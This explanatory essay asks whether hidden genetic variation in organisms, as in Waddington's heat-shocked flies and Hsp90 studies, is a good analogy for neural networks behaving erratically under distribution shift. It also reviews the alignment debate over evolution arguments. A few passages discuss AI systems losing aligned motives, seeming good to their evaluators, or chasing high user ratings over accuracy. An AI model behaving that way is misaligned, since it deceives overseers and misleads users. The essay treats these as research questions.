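# Hidden genetic variation and neural networks in unfamiliar situations: where the comparison fails and what survives

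## What hidden genetic variation is, and how neural networks are trained and tested

Cryptic (hidden) genetic variation consists of genetic differences among organisms that have little or no visible effect in usual conditions but do have one when the environment or genetic background changes. Biologists have discussed it since the 1940s because it may explain how a population can adapt quickly to new conditions. Similarly, artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, can behave uniformly on data like their training data but unpredictably on other data. The resemblance suggests that a trained network might also carry hidden differences that a new situation brings out.

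### Genes, traits and hidden differences

An organism's genotype is the set of gene versions, or alleles, that it carries. Its phenotype is everything observable about it, such as wing shape, body size or behavior. The phenotype depends on the genotype and on the conditions under which the organism develops, such as temperature and food. A population is a group of interbreeding individuals, and its members usually differ at many genes.

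Selection acts on phenotypes. It is called stabilizing selection when individuals with an intermediate form leave more offspring than those that differ from it in either direction. In *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (1953), the geneticist C. H. Waddington argued that stabilizing selection removes odd individuals and, over time, also favors genotypes that develop normally despite small disturbances. He called this property canalization. Buffering is the wider term for any mechanism that keeps a trait the same when genes or conditions vary; canalization is buffering that has evolved. The best-known candidate for a buffering mechanism is Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold.

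Buffering lets hidden variation build up, because selection cannot remove a mutation that never affects the phenotype. Hidden variation can also build up without buffering. An allele may make no difference at ordinary temperatures, in which case its frequency changes only by chance. A rare allele that has an effect only in individuals with two copies is almost as well hidden. So finding hidden variation in a population does not show that canalization has evolved there. In every case, the conditions that expose the differences must have been rare in the population's past, or selection would already have acted on them.

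### Waddington's heat-shocked flies

The wing of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has long veins joined by short crossveins. Waddington worked with a wild Edinburgh strain in which he found no crossvein defects under normal conditions. He exposed pupae (the stage between larva and adult) to 40 °C for four hours, 17 to 23 hours after they had formed. Of the 2,213 adults he classified from this first treatment, 747 were "crossveinless", meaning that the posterior crossvein had a gap or was missing.

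He then started two lines, breeding only crossveinless flies in the upward line and only flies that had kept normal wings in the downward line. He repeated the heat shock in each generation. The shares of heated flies that developed crossveinless wings were as follows.

| Generation | Upward line | Downward line |
|---|---|---|
| Founding stock | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 18.4% |
| 5 | 62.2% | 34.1% |
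| 10 | 70.7% | 23.5% |
| 16 | 84.9% | 6.7% |
| 21 | 96.9% | 27.0% |
| 23 | 96.7% | 13.6% |

The jump at generation 5 appears in both lines and is partly due to a change in method. Waddington had found that pupae aged 21 to 23 hours responded most strongly, and from then on he treated only those. He had no ready explanation for the late rise in the downward line.

He also reared some flies of the upward line without heat shock in every generation. All had normal wings until generation 14, when a few were crossveinless. (His first short report, *Selection of the Genetic Basis of an Acquired Character* (1951), gives generation 12.) By generation 16, crossveinless flies made up 1–2% of the unheated flies. Waddington bred from them and, after further selection, had four "high" lines in which 67% to 95% of flies were crossveinless without heat shock at the standard temperature of 25 °C, and 99%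 or 100% at 18 °C. The original strain produced none at either temperature. Waddington used the name genetic assimilation for this process, in which a trait that at first needed an outside stimulus comes to develop without one.

His crosses pointed to many genes, with important ones on the X chromosome and others on the third chromosome. He suggested that their effects add up, and that in the original stock they were never concentrated enough in one fly to pass a threshold. *Evolution of genetic assimilation* diagrams a version of this idea in which each fly produces a certain amount of an activating factor, the trait appears when that amount exceeds a threshold, and heat shock lowers the threshold. Breeding from the flies that respond to heat raises the average amount, until some flies exceed the normal threshold and show the trait without heat shock.

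Waddington's figures allow a rough estimate of how far the shock moved the threshold. If the amounts follow a bell curve, then in generation 16, when 84.9% of heated flies and 1–2% of unheated flies were affected, the lowered threshold was about one standard deviation below the line's average and the ordinary one was a little over two above it. The shock therefore moved the threshold by about three standard deviations. In the founding stock, only one fly in several hundred, or perhaps one in several thousand, would have reached the ordinary threshold, so almost none of the variation already present among the flies was visible without the shock.

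This explanation requires that the relevant alleles were already in the founding stock. Waddington thought they were, because the response to selection began at once, new mutations would have been needed in many genes, and his populations were too large for a few new mutations to spread so quickly. Others have since repeated the experiment several times, and their results on the wing veins mostly support him. In *Reexamining Waddington* (2022), Marzec, Pelletier and colleagues recreated the crossvein selection in many independent lines and attributed the response largely to hidden variation in many genes. However, they found no evidence for the role Waddington gave to changes in canalization.

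Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025), in *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, selected for a related trait, extra wing veins, in four inbred lines and in a population mixed from all four. The mixed population and one inbred line assimilated the trait. Another inbred line never did, and the other two died out after three generations of heat shock. The inbred line that assimilated the trait started with 3.9 times as much genetic variation as the one that never did. DNA sequencing traced the change to alleles already present in the ancestors. Selection without heat also produced extra veins, which suggests that some of the alleles were initially only partly hidden.

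Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues (2017), in *Canalization by selection of de novo-induced mutations*, found contrary evidence when they followed Waddington's procedure for four other traits, including sepia eye color and forked bristles. According to Genes to Genomes, a publication of the Genetics Society of America, the stable stocks carried deletions or inserted pieces of mobile DNA that the parent flies lacked. New mutations can evidently account for such results in some cases. But they poorly explain the crossvein result, because a third of Waddington's flies responded to the first shock, whereas the traits in the 2017 experiment took four to twelve generations to appear.

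### How a network is trained and tested

Suppose a fruit-packing company wants a program that detects bruised apples in photographs. A neural network for this task converts each photograph into numbers and passes them through layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers by values called weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. There may be millions of weights. The final number is the estimated probability that the apple is bruised.

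The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training photographs. A common loss is the average of −ln p over those photographs, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. The value of −ln p is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps. At each step the computer calculates how the loss L would respond to a slight change in each weight (the gradient, ∇L), and then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it:

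w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for the weights, and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. A training run is one complete training of a network. The starting weights and the order of the photographs are random, and the computer generates both from a number called the random seed. Two runs with the same photographs but different seeds end with different weights, though both networks may sort apples equally well.

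Many designers add weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

The number λ sets the strength of the shrinkage. A weight that has no influence on the loss has a gradient of zero, so only the shrinkage changes it. With ηλ at 0.0001, such a weight falls to about 37% of its starting value after 10,000 steps and to less than 1% after 50,000.

Before training begins, the company sets aside some of its photographs at random to test the network. Accuracy on these held-out test data indicates whether the network can judge apples that were not in the training set. But the held-out photographs come from the same cameras and lamps as the rest. If the company installs the network at a second plant, with yellow lamps and a russet variety of apple, the inputs there will differ from those used in training, which is called distribution shift. A good score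 on the held-out photographs does not guarantee a good one at the second plant.

### The comparison, term by term

Part of the comparison is exact. Ng and Kinjo (2022), in *Computational Modelling of Plasticity-Led Evolution*, review a model of development that the biologist Andreas Wagner introduced in 1996. It represents an embryo as a list of gene activities g, which change from one stage s to the next by the formula

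gᵢ(s+1) = σ(Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ gⱼ(s))

The number Gᵢⱼ is the effect of gene j on gene i, and σ is a function that switches a gene on or off. The matrix G represents the genome, and the state the activities settle into represents the adult phenotype. In some versions, the starting activities represent the environment. A recurrent neural network, which repeatedly feeds its output back in as input, follows the same formula with weights in place of G.

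Others have extended the parallel from development to evolution as a whole. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, propose that selection can exploit regularities common to past environments, so that new phenotypes with the same regularities may be useful in new environments. Similarly, a designer hopes that a network trained on some apples will correctly judge others. *Evolutionary Connectionism* describes the link between learning and evolution as "much more than a superficial analogy".

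Someone applying this to erratic AI systems would argue roughly as follows. Selection in past environments shaped genotypes, and gradient descent on training data shaped weights. Both processes corrected only what mattered in familiar conditions, so genes and weights could vary along neutral directions, meaning in ways that didn't affect performance in those conditions. Deployment then brings out differences between networks that had looked alike, as heat did with Waddington's pupae.

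| Biology | Machine learning | In the apple example |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype | Weights | The sorter's multipliers |
| Phenotype | Behavior | Its verdicts on photographs |
| Fitness | Low loss | Few confident mistakes |
| Past environments | Training data | Photographs from the first plant |
| New environment | Deployment under distribution shift | Yellow lamps, russet apples |
| Individuals in a population | Models from different training runs | Sorters trained with different seeds |
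| Hidden genetic variation | Differences along neutral directions | Weights that affect only verdicts under yellow light |
| Genetic assimilation | Retraining on new data | Further training at the second plant |

Ng and Kinjo accept several of these pairs, including assimilation and retraining, but reject the one for hidden genetic variation. They think machine learning has no counterpart to it because training tends to eliminate weights that do not improve performance.

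The word "erratic" also has two meanings here. If the company trains ten sorters with ten seeds and sends them all to the second plant, they may disagree about the same apple, and the size of that disagreement is the between-run variance. A single fixed model may also give different results when it repeats a task, as a chatbot does when it picks its words partly at random. This is within-model variance. If all ten sorters call every russet apple bruised every time, the failure is systematic, not erratic.

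Organisms and networks differ in four respects that bear on the comparison:

- Evolution works through random mutation and the selection of whole organisms. Gradient descent calculates a change for each weight that should lower the loss, and weight decay shrinks the weights that have no effect on it.
- A new environment acts on many genetically different individuals at once. A company typically installs one trained model, and every copy of it has the same weights.
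- Nobody chose the past environments of a wild fly population. Designers choose their training data, and they can add photographs taken under yellow lamps before the second plant opens.
- Designers can also train a network for robustness on purpose, with deliberately altered or hostile inputs, so that its behavior stays the same under them. Evolved buffering arises only from the conditions and mutations that a population happened to meet.

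## Three views of the comparison

People who compare evolution with the training of neural networks draw different conclusions. Some think the two processes are alike in the ways that matter and treat evolution as evidence of what training will produce. Others think the processes differ too much for that. A third group accepts the likeness but finds it reassuring, because evolved systems often cope well with new conditions.

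Few of these people discuss hidden genetic variation itself. Ng and Kinjo compare it directly with machine learning in one paragraph of their review. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, and Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, come close to the comparison while arguing about other things. Writers on AI safety discuss evolution in general, and nearly always use humans as their only example. They ask whether a whole species behaves differently in new conditions, whereas hidden variation concerns differences among its members, so an argument that holds for one can fail for the other.

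### The comparison holds

The formula that gene-network models share with recurrent neural networks describes how a finished network runs. Some biologists also claim that selection changes the connections between genes as a learning rule would. The best-known proponents are Richard Watson of the University of Southampton and Eörs Szathmáry of the Parmenides Foundation in Munich. According to the University of Southampton, they use formal analogies to transfer specific models and results between the two fields. In the World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016), the researchers summarize the claim as "gene networks evolve like neural networks learn".

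*Evolutionary Connectionism* illustrates this with an allele that controls how strongly two traits vary together. Where conditions favor a change in both traits in the same direction, individuals whose traits rise and fall together do best, and the population evolves a positive correlation. Where conditions favor an increase in one trait and a decrease in the other, it evolves a negative correlation. Hebb's rule, one of the oldest learning rules for neural networks, has a similar effect. It changes the weight between units i and j by

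Δwᵢⱼ = r xᵢxⱼ

where r is a small positive number and each activity x is either +1 or −1. The weight rises when the two units agree and falls when they differ. Over many past environments, either process leaves a record in the connections of what went together.

Such a record may last a long time. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* (2024) cites experiments in which researchers induced several species of the ant genus *Pheidole* to produce a "supersoldier" caste in the laboratory. The article describes this as a developmental program that the ants had kept unused for 45 to 60 million years. Because whole species shared this hidden ability, it was not hidden variation. The ability's counterpart in machine learning would be a behavior that every training run produces but only unusual inputs bring out. All ten apple sorters would then make the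 same mistake at the second plant.

Responses that selection never tested can also turn out well. *How to fit in* describes simulated cells that evolved under some combinations of conditions but not others. The cells sometimes responded correctly to the missing combinations, much as a learning system can infer a whole function from part of the data. This is evidence for the comparison, but it gives no reason to expect scattered or erratic behavior in new conditions.

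Watson has since put less emphasis on selection. In *Evolution by natural induction*, Watson, Levin and Lewens (2025) propose that a network can adapt without selection if its connections give way slightly under stress and it is occasionally disturbed. They consider the resulting reorganization equivalent to associative learning. If they are right, a single organism resembles a single neural network during training more closely than the standard account allows. The proposal does not strengthen the comparison with hidden genetic variation, which requires a population whose members differ.

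Mitchell and Cheney start from the autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its inputs after compressing them through a narrow middle layer. When the network is trained on pictures of horses, that layer has room only for a short code that captures what horses have in common. The second half of the network, the decoder, can then build pictures of new horses from this code. In their comparison, the genome is the code, evolution is the process that produced it, and the developing embryo is the decoder.

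Mitchell and Cheney describe several ways in which organisms can come to differ, and these match kinds of unreliability in neural networks. Because many genes contribute to each trait, an organism tolerates many single changes to its DNA. These changes accumulate in the population and can later combine to alter the phenotype. This is close to hidden genetic variation and corresponds to between-run variance. Molecular noise also makes genetically identical organisms differ, just as a variational autoencoder, which draws its code partly at random, generates a different horse each time. This resembles within-model variance. Finally, altered circumstances can push development into a stable state far from the normal range, which selection never shaped. Mitchell and Cheney give cancer as an example and attribute such states to the structure of the network, so organisms with similar genomes should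 share them, and a corresponding failure in AI systems would be systematic.

Mitchell and Cheney claim that a genome and an autoencoder share some abstract principles, not that a genome is an autoencoder. They point out that each machine-learning model starts learning from random weights, whereas an organism inherits a genome that evolution has already shaped. They leave open how evolution differs from back-propagation, the usual method of calculating the gradients used to train neural networks. They use ideas about networks to explain organisms and draw no conclusions about how AI systems fail.

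Most people who reason from organisms to AI systems work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares devote much of the fourth chapter to evolution. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* calls their use of it a cautionary tale for anyone who expects that selecting friendly responses will produce a friendly AI. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* summarizes the argument as saying that evolution optimized humans purely for reproductive fitness, yet people happily use condoms. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares also think that foreseeing what AI systems will do once they have more power will be as hard as it would have been to foresee that humans would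 enjoy ice cream or that peacocks would grow large colorful tails.

Soares uses the same model in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He doubts that capable AI systems would help their developers align them, any more than humans would adopt eugenics to maximize inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on through its own offspring and through relatives.

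An obvious objection is that gradient descent is not natural selection. In Zack Davis's *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a dialogue between the pessimist Doomimir and the optimist Simplicia, Doomimir admits the differences but says, "I don't think the differences are relevant to the morals I draw." He argues that humans are the only known case in which an optimization process has produced general intelligence, and that the concept of fitness appears nowhere in what humans want. He says parental love used to track fitness closely, but the connection is much weaker in industrial societies, and he expects it to disappear if people ever leave their biological bodies.

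Simplicia answers that training often produces what the designers trained for, and cites a network that learned modular addition (addition that keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number). Doomimir partly agrees. If a search picked the shortest program that gave correct answers on all inputs up to a googol (10^100), he would expect that program to be correct on larger inputs too. But he thinks this is a fact about those particular training inputs, test inputs and search method, and denies that it supports any general rule that a trained system will want what its trainers hoped.

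This concession weakens his earlier statement. If behavior on new inputs depends on the search method, the differences between natural selection and gradient descent are relevant because they may change the outcome. The human case still supports the narrower point that optimizing for a criterion need not produce a system that pursues it, so anyone who expects an AI system to do so needs a reason based on the details of its training. The argument also has little bearing on erratic behavior, because Doomimir describes a change that people in industrial societies share, which is closer to a systematic failure.

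### The comparison fails

Ng and Kinjo's objection concerns how neural networks are trained. They report that gene-network models reproduce hidden genetic variation. In simulations by Espinosa-Soto and colleagues, the populations that best resisted mutation also had the most varied genotypes and showed the widest range of phenotypes after a large change in the environment. Recurrent neural networks follow the same formula, so they can carry hidden variation too. If trained networks lack it, the cause must be how engineers train them.

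Ng and Kinjo liken training to Lamarckian evolution, in which organisms pass on characteristics they have acquired, because training changes the weights to reduce the error. They hold that neutral weights tend to disappear because removing them simplifies a model and makes its predictions more robust.

Ng and Kinjo offer no experiment or citation for the claim about weights, and its truth depends on what counts as neutral. A weight that has no influence on the output is easy to remove, since an engineer can delete it and weight decay will shrink it. But two weights can both matter while the balance between them does not. Suppose that under the white lamps of the first plant a bruise darkens the red part and the blue part of a photograph equally. A very simple apple sorter adds the two:

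score = w₁ · (darkening in red) + w₂ · (darkening in blue)

Only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects how the sorter classifies the training photographs. One training run may end with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and another with 0.1 and 0.9, and the two sorters will classify every apple at the first plant the same way. Yellow lamps give little blue light, so at the second plant the first sorter will still detect most bruises, but the second will miss many of them.

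Gradient descent alone never removes this difference between the runs. The two darkening values are equal in every training photograph, so each step changes both weights by the same amount and leaves w₁ − w₂ as the random starting weights set it. Weight decay removes the difference by shrinking w₁ − w₂ a little at every step, which pulls the two weights in each sorter toward each other. In this small case, Ng and Kinjo's claim is correct if the designers use weight decay and train for long enough. Whether it is correct for networks with many layers has to be tested in experiments.

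Quintin Pope (2023) objects to a different part of the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI system's capabilities will suddenly outrun its developers' ability to control its aims, as human capabilities outran anything that evolution had built directly. Pope describes evolution as a process on two levels. Genes specify a brain, the brain learns throughout life, and death then erases what it learned, except for what culture passes on. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step of evolution. AI developers do not divide their computing power in this way because they find it more efficient to train one large model than to search over millions of small learners and delete each one.

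Pope argues that because modern people learn from modern experience from birth, a person in a modern city is not like a trained network in deployment. He treats ancestral and modern humans as different training runs on different data. On this view, their different behavior tells us little about what one network with fixed weights will do under distribution shift.

The strength of this objection depends on what the genome corresponds to. Ng and Kinjo pair it with the weights, and they pair an organism's development with the running of the network. Pope pairs the genome with the design of the learner. Midler and Vazquez (2026) model evolution as setting the starting condition of a network that then learns, which fits Pope's pairing. They contrast this with genetic algorithms, which add random changes to the weights of the best-performing networks in each generation.

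Neither pairing suits every trait. Pope's objection is weak against a comparison based on Waddington's experiment, because a fly does not learn its wing veins, but it is much stronger against arguments from human motives. If the genome corresponds to the design of the learner, the counterpart of hidden genetic variation would be a set of designs that produce equally good networks from the usual data but networks of differing quality from new data. That could well occur, but it is a different problem from a finished network that behaves erratically.

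Critics of the evolution argument also point out that developers control the training conditions. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope replies to the ice cream example that the ancestral environment contained no ice cream, so evolution could not penalize the taste for it, whereas developers can penalize behavior they dislike. Simplicia similarly argues in Davis's dialogue that evolution gives feedback only through reproductive success, while developers can supply as much supervision as they like, including billions of examples of the desired output. For related reasons, *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that breeding is a better model than evolution in the wild. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes the more basic objection that the arguments in Yudkowsky and Soares's book lack evidence.

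Newer training methods have reopened part of the dispute. Developers now often use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, on models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In the comments on Pope's essay, one reader asked whether such a model, which does a lot of work between updates, resembles the inner learner that Pope thought no sensible developer would build. Another replied that the two still differ because training can act on the contents of the reasoning, whereas evolution cannot write an organism's perceptions into the genes of its offspring. The same reader added that the model keeps its weights after each chain of reasoning, while every organism must learn from scratch.

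### The opposite lesson

Frank, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Irvine, argues from machine learning to biology. Machine-learning researchers have found that a model's error on new data peaks when the model has just enough adjustable parameters to fit its training data exactly, a point called the interpolation threshold, and then falls again as more parameters are added. This pattern is called double descent. Older statistical theory predicted that a model with too many parameters would memorize its training data, including the errors in them, and do badly on new data. For example, a curve with ten free coefficients can pass through ten measured points, but generally only one such curve exists, and it has to bend to fit every measurement error. With a thousand coefficients, countless curves pass through the ten points, and many of them are smooth.

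Frank expects the same of genomes. He treats regulatory connections between genes as parameters, past selection as training data and novel environments as test data. Because evolution penalizes complexity only weakly, he thinks genomes can pass well beyond the threshold. He predicts that yeast will generalize better than bacteria, multicellular organisms better than single cells, and old regulatory circuits better than recent ones. The article contains no new data, and Frank notes that few studies have examined how regulatory networks generalize to novel inputs.

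Frank relies on three theories of why extra parameters help. One, which he takes from Wilson (2025), is that when many solutions fit the data equally well, gradient-based learning tends to find simple, smooth ones, partly because simple solutions occupy larger regions of the space of possible weights and are easier to find. Random mutation and selection may also find solutions in larger regions more easily. The preference that comes from following gradients needs a separate argument to apply to genomes, and Frank does not give one.

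Transtrum and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of aliasing, the confusion of real structure with noise. At the interpolation threshold, a model needs every parameter to reproduce its data, so it has no spare capacity to separate noise from pattern. Additional parameters provide that capacity. Frank comes closest to discussing hidden genetic variation when he applies this theory to biology. He writes that different regulatory mappings may produce the same phenotype in every environment so far encountered and "diverge in a new environment". He expects extra dimensions to help a regulatory circuit separate what selection generally favors from the accidents of its history, which should make such divergence less damaging.

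The remaining theory, from Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), concerns the directions in which data vary. It is easiest to see in a linear model fitted by least squares. There, noise in the training data causes an error on a new input x equal to

Σᵣ (x·vᵣ) nᵣ / σᵣ

Each vᵣ is a direction in which the training inputs vary, and σᵣ measures how much they vary in it. x·vᵣ is how far the new input extends in that direction, and nᵣ is the noise that the fit picks up there. The error is large if the training inputs hardly varied in some direction and the new input lies far along it. Near the threshold, some of the σᵣ are close to zero. Adding parameters raises the smallest of them and spreads the error thinly over many directions. In Frank's biological version, past environments may have varied mostly in one way, so selection tuned the organism's responses to that kind of change and left its responses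 to other kinds poorly tuned. A larger regulatory network should then have many small mismatches in a new environment instead of a single severe one.

The evidence for double descent comes mostly from held-out test data that resemble the training data, which limits what Frank can conclude. He does not distinguish such data from inputs under distribution shift, so he leaves open whether the second descent also occurs under shift. Schaeffer and colleagues' theory partly answers this question because it covers directions that the training data sampled weakly, but it does not help with a direction in which the training data never varied. A linear model that fits its data with the smallest possible weights gives such a direction zero weight, so it ignores any effect the direction has. Extra parameters cannot supply the missing information. A sorter whose training photographs were all taken under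 identical lamps would have this problem at the second plant.

Frank's subject is also average error, which is related to erratic behavior but different from it. For a given input with correct answer y, the squared error averaged over many training runs can be split into two parts:

average of (f − y)² = (average of f − y)² + between-run variance

where f is the output of one trained network. Between-run variance can therefore never exceed the average squared error. If larger networks have a very low error on held-out photographs, they must also nearly agree with one another on them. For russet apples under yellow lamps, neither the average error nor the disagreement is known until someone measures it.

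In the alignment debate, some people find human evolution reassuring. They argue that selection acted on particular traits, such as the desire for sex and the wish to protect children, and never on fitness as such, which only measures how strongly selection favored each trait. Simplicia makes part of this case in *The Standard Analogy*. We say that a farmer who selects cows for milk is breeding them for milk, not for fitness, and by the same standard evolution optimized humans to mate, hunt, gather, find allies and avoid disease. Most people still do these things or their modern equivalents, and most still want children and care for them. On this reading, the traits that selection favored have survived a very large change of environment, so a developer who trains an AI system directly for some behavior should expect that behavior to persist.

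In much of the world, the same desires now lead to fewer children than before, even though selection favored them partly because they led to children. A developer may face the same problem if a trained habit, such as giving answers that users rate highly, persists in conditions where it no longer produces the accurate answers that the ratings were meant to encourage.

### Where the views differ on the facts

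Experiments could settle part of the disagreement, for example by showing whether differences along neutral directions survive training. Ng and Kinjo expect training to remove most of them. The argument that a trained network carries something like hidden genetic variation requires these differences to survive and to affect behavior in new conditions. Frank takes a position in between. He thinks that many equally good solutions exist but that learning favors the ones that generalize. Researchers can test for surviving differences by training the same network with many different seeds and comparing the results on unfamiliar inputs. If the results are similar on held-out data but differ on unfamiliar inputs, the training is underspecified, meaning that the same procedure can produce models that will behave differently in use.

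Frank also disagrees with Ng and Kinjo about spare weights. Ng and Kinjo say engineers eliminate them partly to make predictions more robust, whereas Frank says large systems generalize because they have surplus parameters. Both views could be right if training shrinks the weights that do nothing and still leaves more weights than the data require. To find out whether size helps in new conditions, researchers would have to test networks of increasing size on shifted data as well as on held-out data.

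It also matters whether failures in new conditions differ from run to run. The company could compare the verdicts of its ten apple sorters to detect disagreement, or take a majority vote to reduce it, but neither step helps with a mistake that all ten share. The alignment pessimists worry mainly about shared failures. *Sharp left turn discourse* (2025) states the worry without relying on fitness or contraception, as the question of whether an AI system's motivation to be obedient or helpful would withstand "wrenching distribution shifts", such as repeated changes in the system's own ideas. Pope and Simplicia expect broad training data and plentiful supervision to prevent much of this. Doomimir answers that good behavior during training is weak evidence, because training has optimized the system to seem good to the people who judge it.

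The argument from hidden genetic variation to erratic AI systems also depends on a biological claim, that new environments usually release a lot of variation in organisms. Waddington's fly experiments support this for one trait, under a heat shock he chose because it produced visible defects. If most new environments release little variation, even a perfect match between genomes and networks would give little reason to expect erratic behavior from AI systems.

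## How much hidden variation new environments release in organisms

Some biologists have studied the release of hidden variation by disabling a mechanism they suspected of hiding it and recording what appeared. Others have raised families of organisms in familiar and unfamiliar conditions and measured how much the families differed in each. Much of the debate about hidden variation concerns the protein Hsp90.

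### Hsp90 as a buffer

Most proteins must fold into a particular shape to work. According to *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*, Hsp90 interacts directly or indirectly with about 10% of an organism's proteins, and many of those it helps to fold regulate development. A mutation that makes one of these proteins slightly unstable may have no visible effect as long as Hsp90 keeps the protein in shape. Heat and other stresses damage many proteins at once, which take up much of the available Hsp90, and the effects of mutations it had hidden may begin to show.

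In 1998 the biologists Rutherford and Lindquist tested this idea on fruit flies that carried one defective copy of *Hsp83*, the gene for Hsp90. As *Hsp90 Inhibitors and the Reduction of Anti-Cancer Drug Resistance* recounts, a small share of these flies had deformities in various parts of the body. Rutherford and Lindquist bred from the deformed flies, and after several generations nearly 100% of the flies had the deformity, even when a normal copy of the gene had fully restored Hsp90 activity. This was genetic assimilation, as in Waddington's experiment. Geldanamycin, a drug that blocks Hsp90, gave similar results. A commentary, *Hsp90 depletion goes wild*, adds that different strains of flies developed different deformities, as one would expect if each strain carried its own hidden alleles.

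In a follow-up, *Modularity and Intrinsic Evolvability of Hsp90-Buffered Change*, Carey, Gorman and Rutherford (2006) compared six closely related lines of flies, some of which they had selected for a deformed eye and the others against it. All six lines came from a handful of flies, yet the share of flies with the deformity differed up to 120-fold between lines, so a few founders had evidently carried enough hidden variation for a very large response. The lines did not differ measurably in viability, lifespan or competitive fitness, which counts against the objection that such variation is always harmful and therefore useless to evolution.

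Rutherford and Lindquist called Hsp90 a capacitor, after the electrical component that stores and releases charge. They proposed that Hsp90 makes organisms robust to mutation, so mutations build up unseen until stress exposes them. Later experiments on yeast and the plant *Arabidopsis* seemed to show the same effect. But all this evidence came from alleles that had survived in living populations, so it doesn't show what Hsp90 does to mutations in general.

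### How selection can create the appearance of a buffer

Hsp90 can hide the effects of some mutations and enable the effects of others. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* describes a case of each. In the worm *C. elegans*, a mutation that disables the gene *tbx-9* causes abnormal development in around 70% of embryos with little Hsp90, and a high level of Hsp90 significantly reduces the damage. In the fungus *Candida albicans*, lowering Hsp90 activity reduced the number of mutants that could resist a drug, so some resistance mutations apparently need Hsp90 to have any effect. Geneticists say that Hsp90 buffers the worm mutation and potentiates the fungal ones.

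Schell, Mullis and Ehrenreich (2016), in *Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map*, explain why this matters for the older experiments. In a wild population with working Hsp90, potentiated mutations have visible effects, so stabilizing selection removes many of them, while buffered mutations have no visible effects and remain. After many generations the population may contain mostly buffered alleles, even if they made up a small minority of the mutations that arose. Blocking Hsp90 will then increase visible variation, whether or not Hsp90 buffers most new mutations.

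To separate the two explanations, researchers need mutations that selection has not filtered. Geiler-Samerotte, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90*, used 94 lines of baker's yeast descended from one strain. In an earlier experiment, researchers had restarted each line 100 times over about 2,062 generations, each time from a single colony picked at random whatever its size. Even slow-growing mutants therefore survived, and each line accumulated about four single-letter changes per genome, along with more changes in repetitive DNA. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues photographed cells from every line with and without geldanamycin, a drug that blocks Hsp90, at a dose that barely affected growth. They condensed 132 measurements of cell shape into 29 composite traits and tested whether the drug made the lines differ more or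 less from one another. They then repeated the experiment on strains with other histories.

| Strains | Past selection | Differences among strains with Hsp90 blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 94 lines with new mutations | Very little | Significantly smaller in 7 of 29 traits, larger in none |
| 78 offspring of a cross between two distantly related strains | On the alleles, but not on their new combinations | Mostly smaller |
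| Four collections of wild and brewing strains | On alleles and combinations | Mostly larger |

Only the strains that selection had filtered behaved as the capacitor idea predicts. For new mutations, Hsp90 enabled differences more often than it hid them. Both effects were small compared with the differences in how the lines with new mutations responded to the drug. Their responses differed in 27 of the 29 traits, but mostly changed the order of the lines and barely changed the spread. In some lines, for example, the nucleus moved closer to the cell wall, and in others it moved away.

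The drug might have acted by slowing growth and not through Hsp90, so Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues also tested radicicol, a chemically unrelated drug that blocks Hsp90. The lines responded to both drugs in nearly the same way, with a median correlation of 0.95, against 0.76 when the researchers instead shortened the growing time. The study covers only the shape of yeast cells, and Hsp90 may well protect particular traits in other species, as it does in the worms. But a second candidate buffer, HTZ1, a protein that helps package DNA, failed a very similar test. According to *Histone Variant HTZ1 Shows Extensive Epistasis with, but Does Not Increase Robustness*, researchers had not shown that any specific gene product protects organisms against naturally occurring mutations beyond a baseline level.

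Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues also reinterpret some of the plant experiments. Blocking Hsp90 with a drug in inbred lines of *Arabidopsis* produced odd forms that a few untreated plants of the same lines also showed. The drug may therefore have increased the differences among genetically identical plants. In neural networks, the counterpart would be within-model variance, not hidden differences between training runs.

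Hidden variation can still be common in nature. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues say their results confirm that natural populations are rich in buffered alleles. They dispute only the explanation for this surplus, which they attribute to selection.

### Hidden variation without a buffer

Waddington thought that stabilizing selection would gradually make development more resistant to disturbance. Hermisson, Hansen and Wagner (2003) modeled this mathematically and found that stabilizing selection does not generally canalize the trait it acts on. In their model, it mainly buffers genes with high mutation rates, often while weakening the buffering of others. According to *Why and how genetic canalization evolves in gene regulatory networks*, natural selection easily explains why organisms resist changes in their surroundings, but their resistance to mutation is harder to explain.

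Hidden variation does not require such resistance. *The Population Genetic Theory of Hidden Variation and Genetic Robustness* (Hermisson and Wagner, 2004) showed that its release is a general property of models in which a gene's effect depends on other genes (epistasis) or on the environment (genotype-by-environment interaction). In these models, genetic variance increases after a change of environment even if the organism is just as robust to mutation in the new conditions as in the old ones.

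A made-up example shows how this can happen. In a simple model the genetic variance of a trait is

V = Σᵢ 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)aᵢ²

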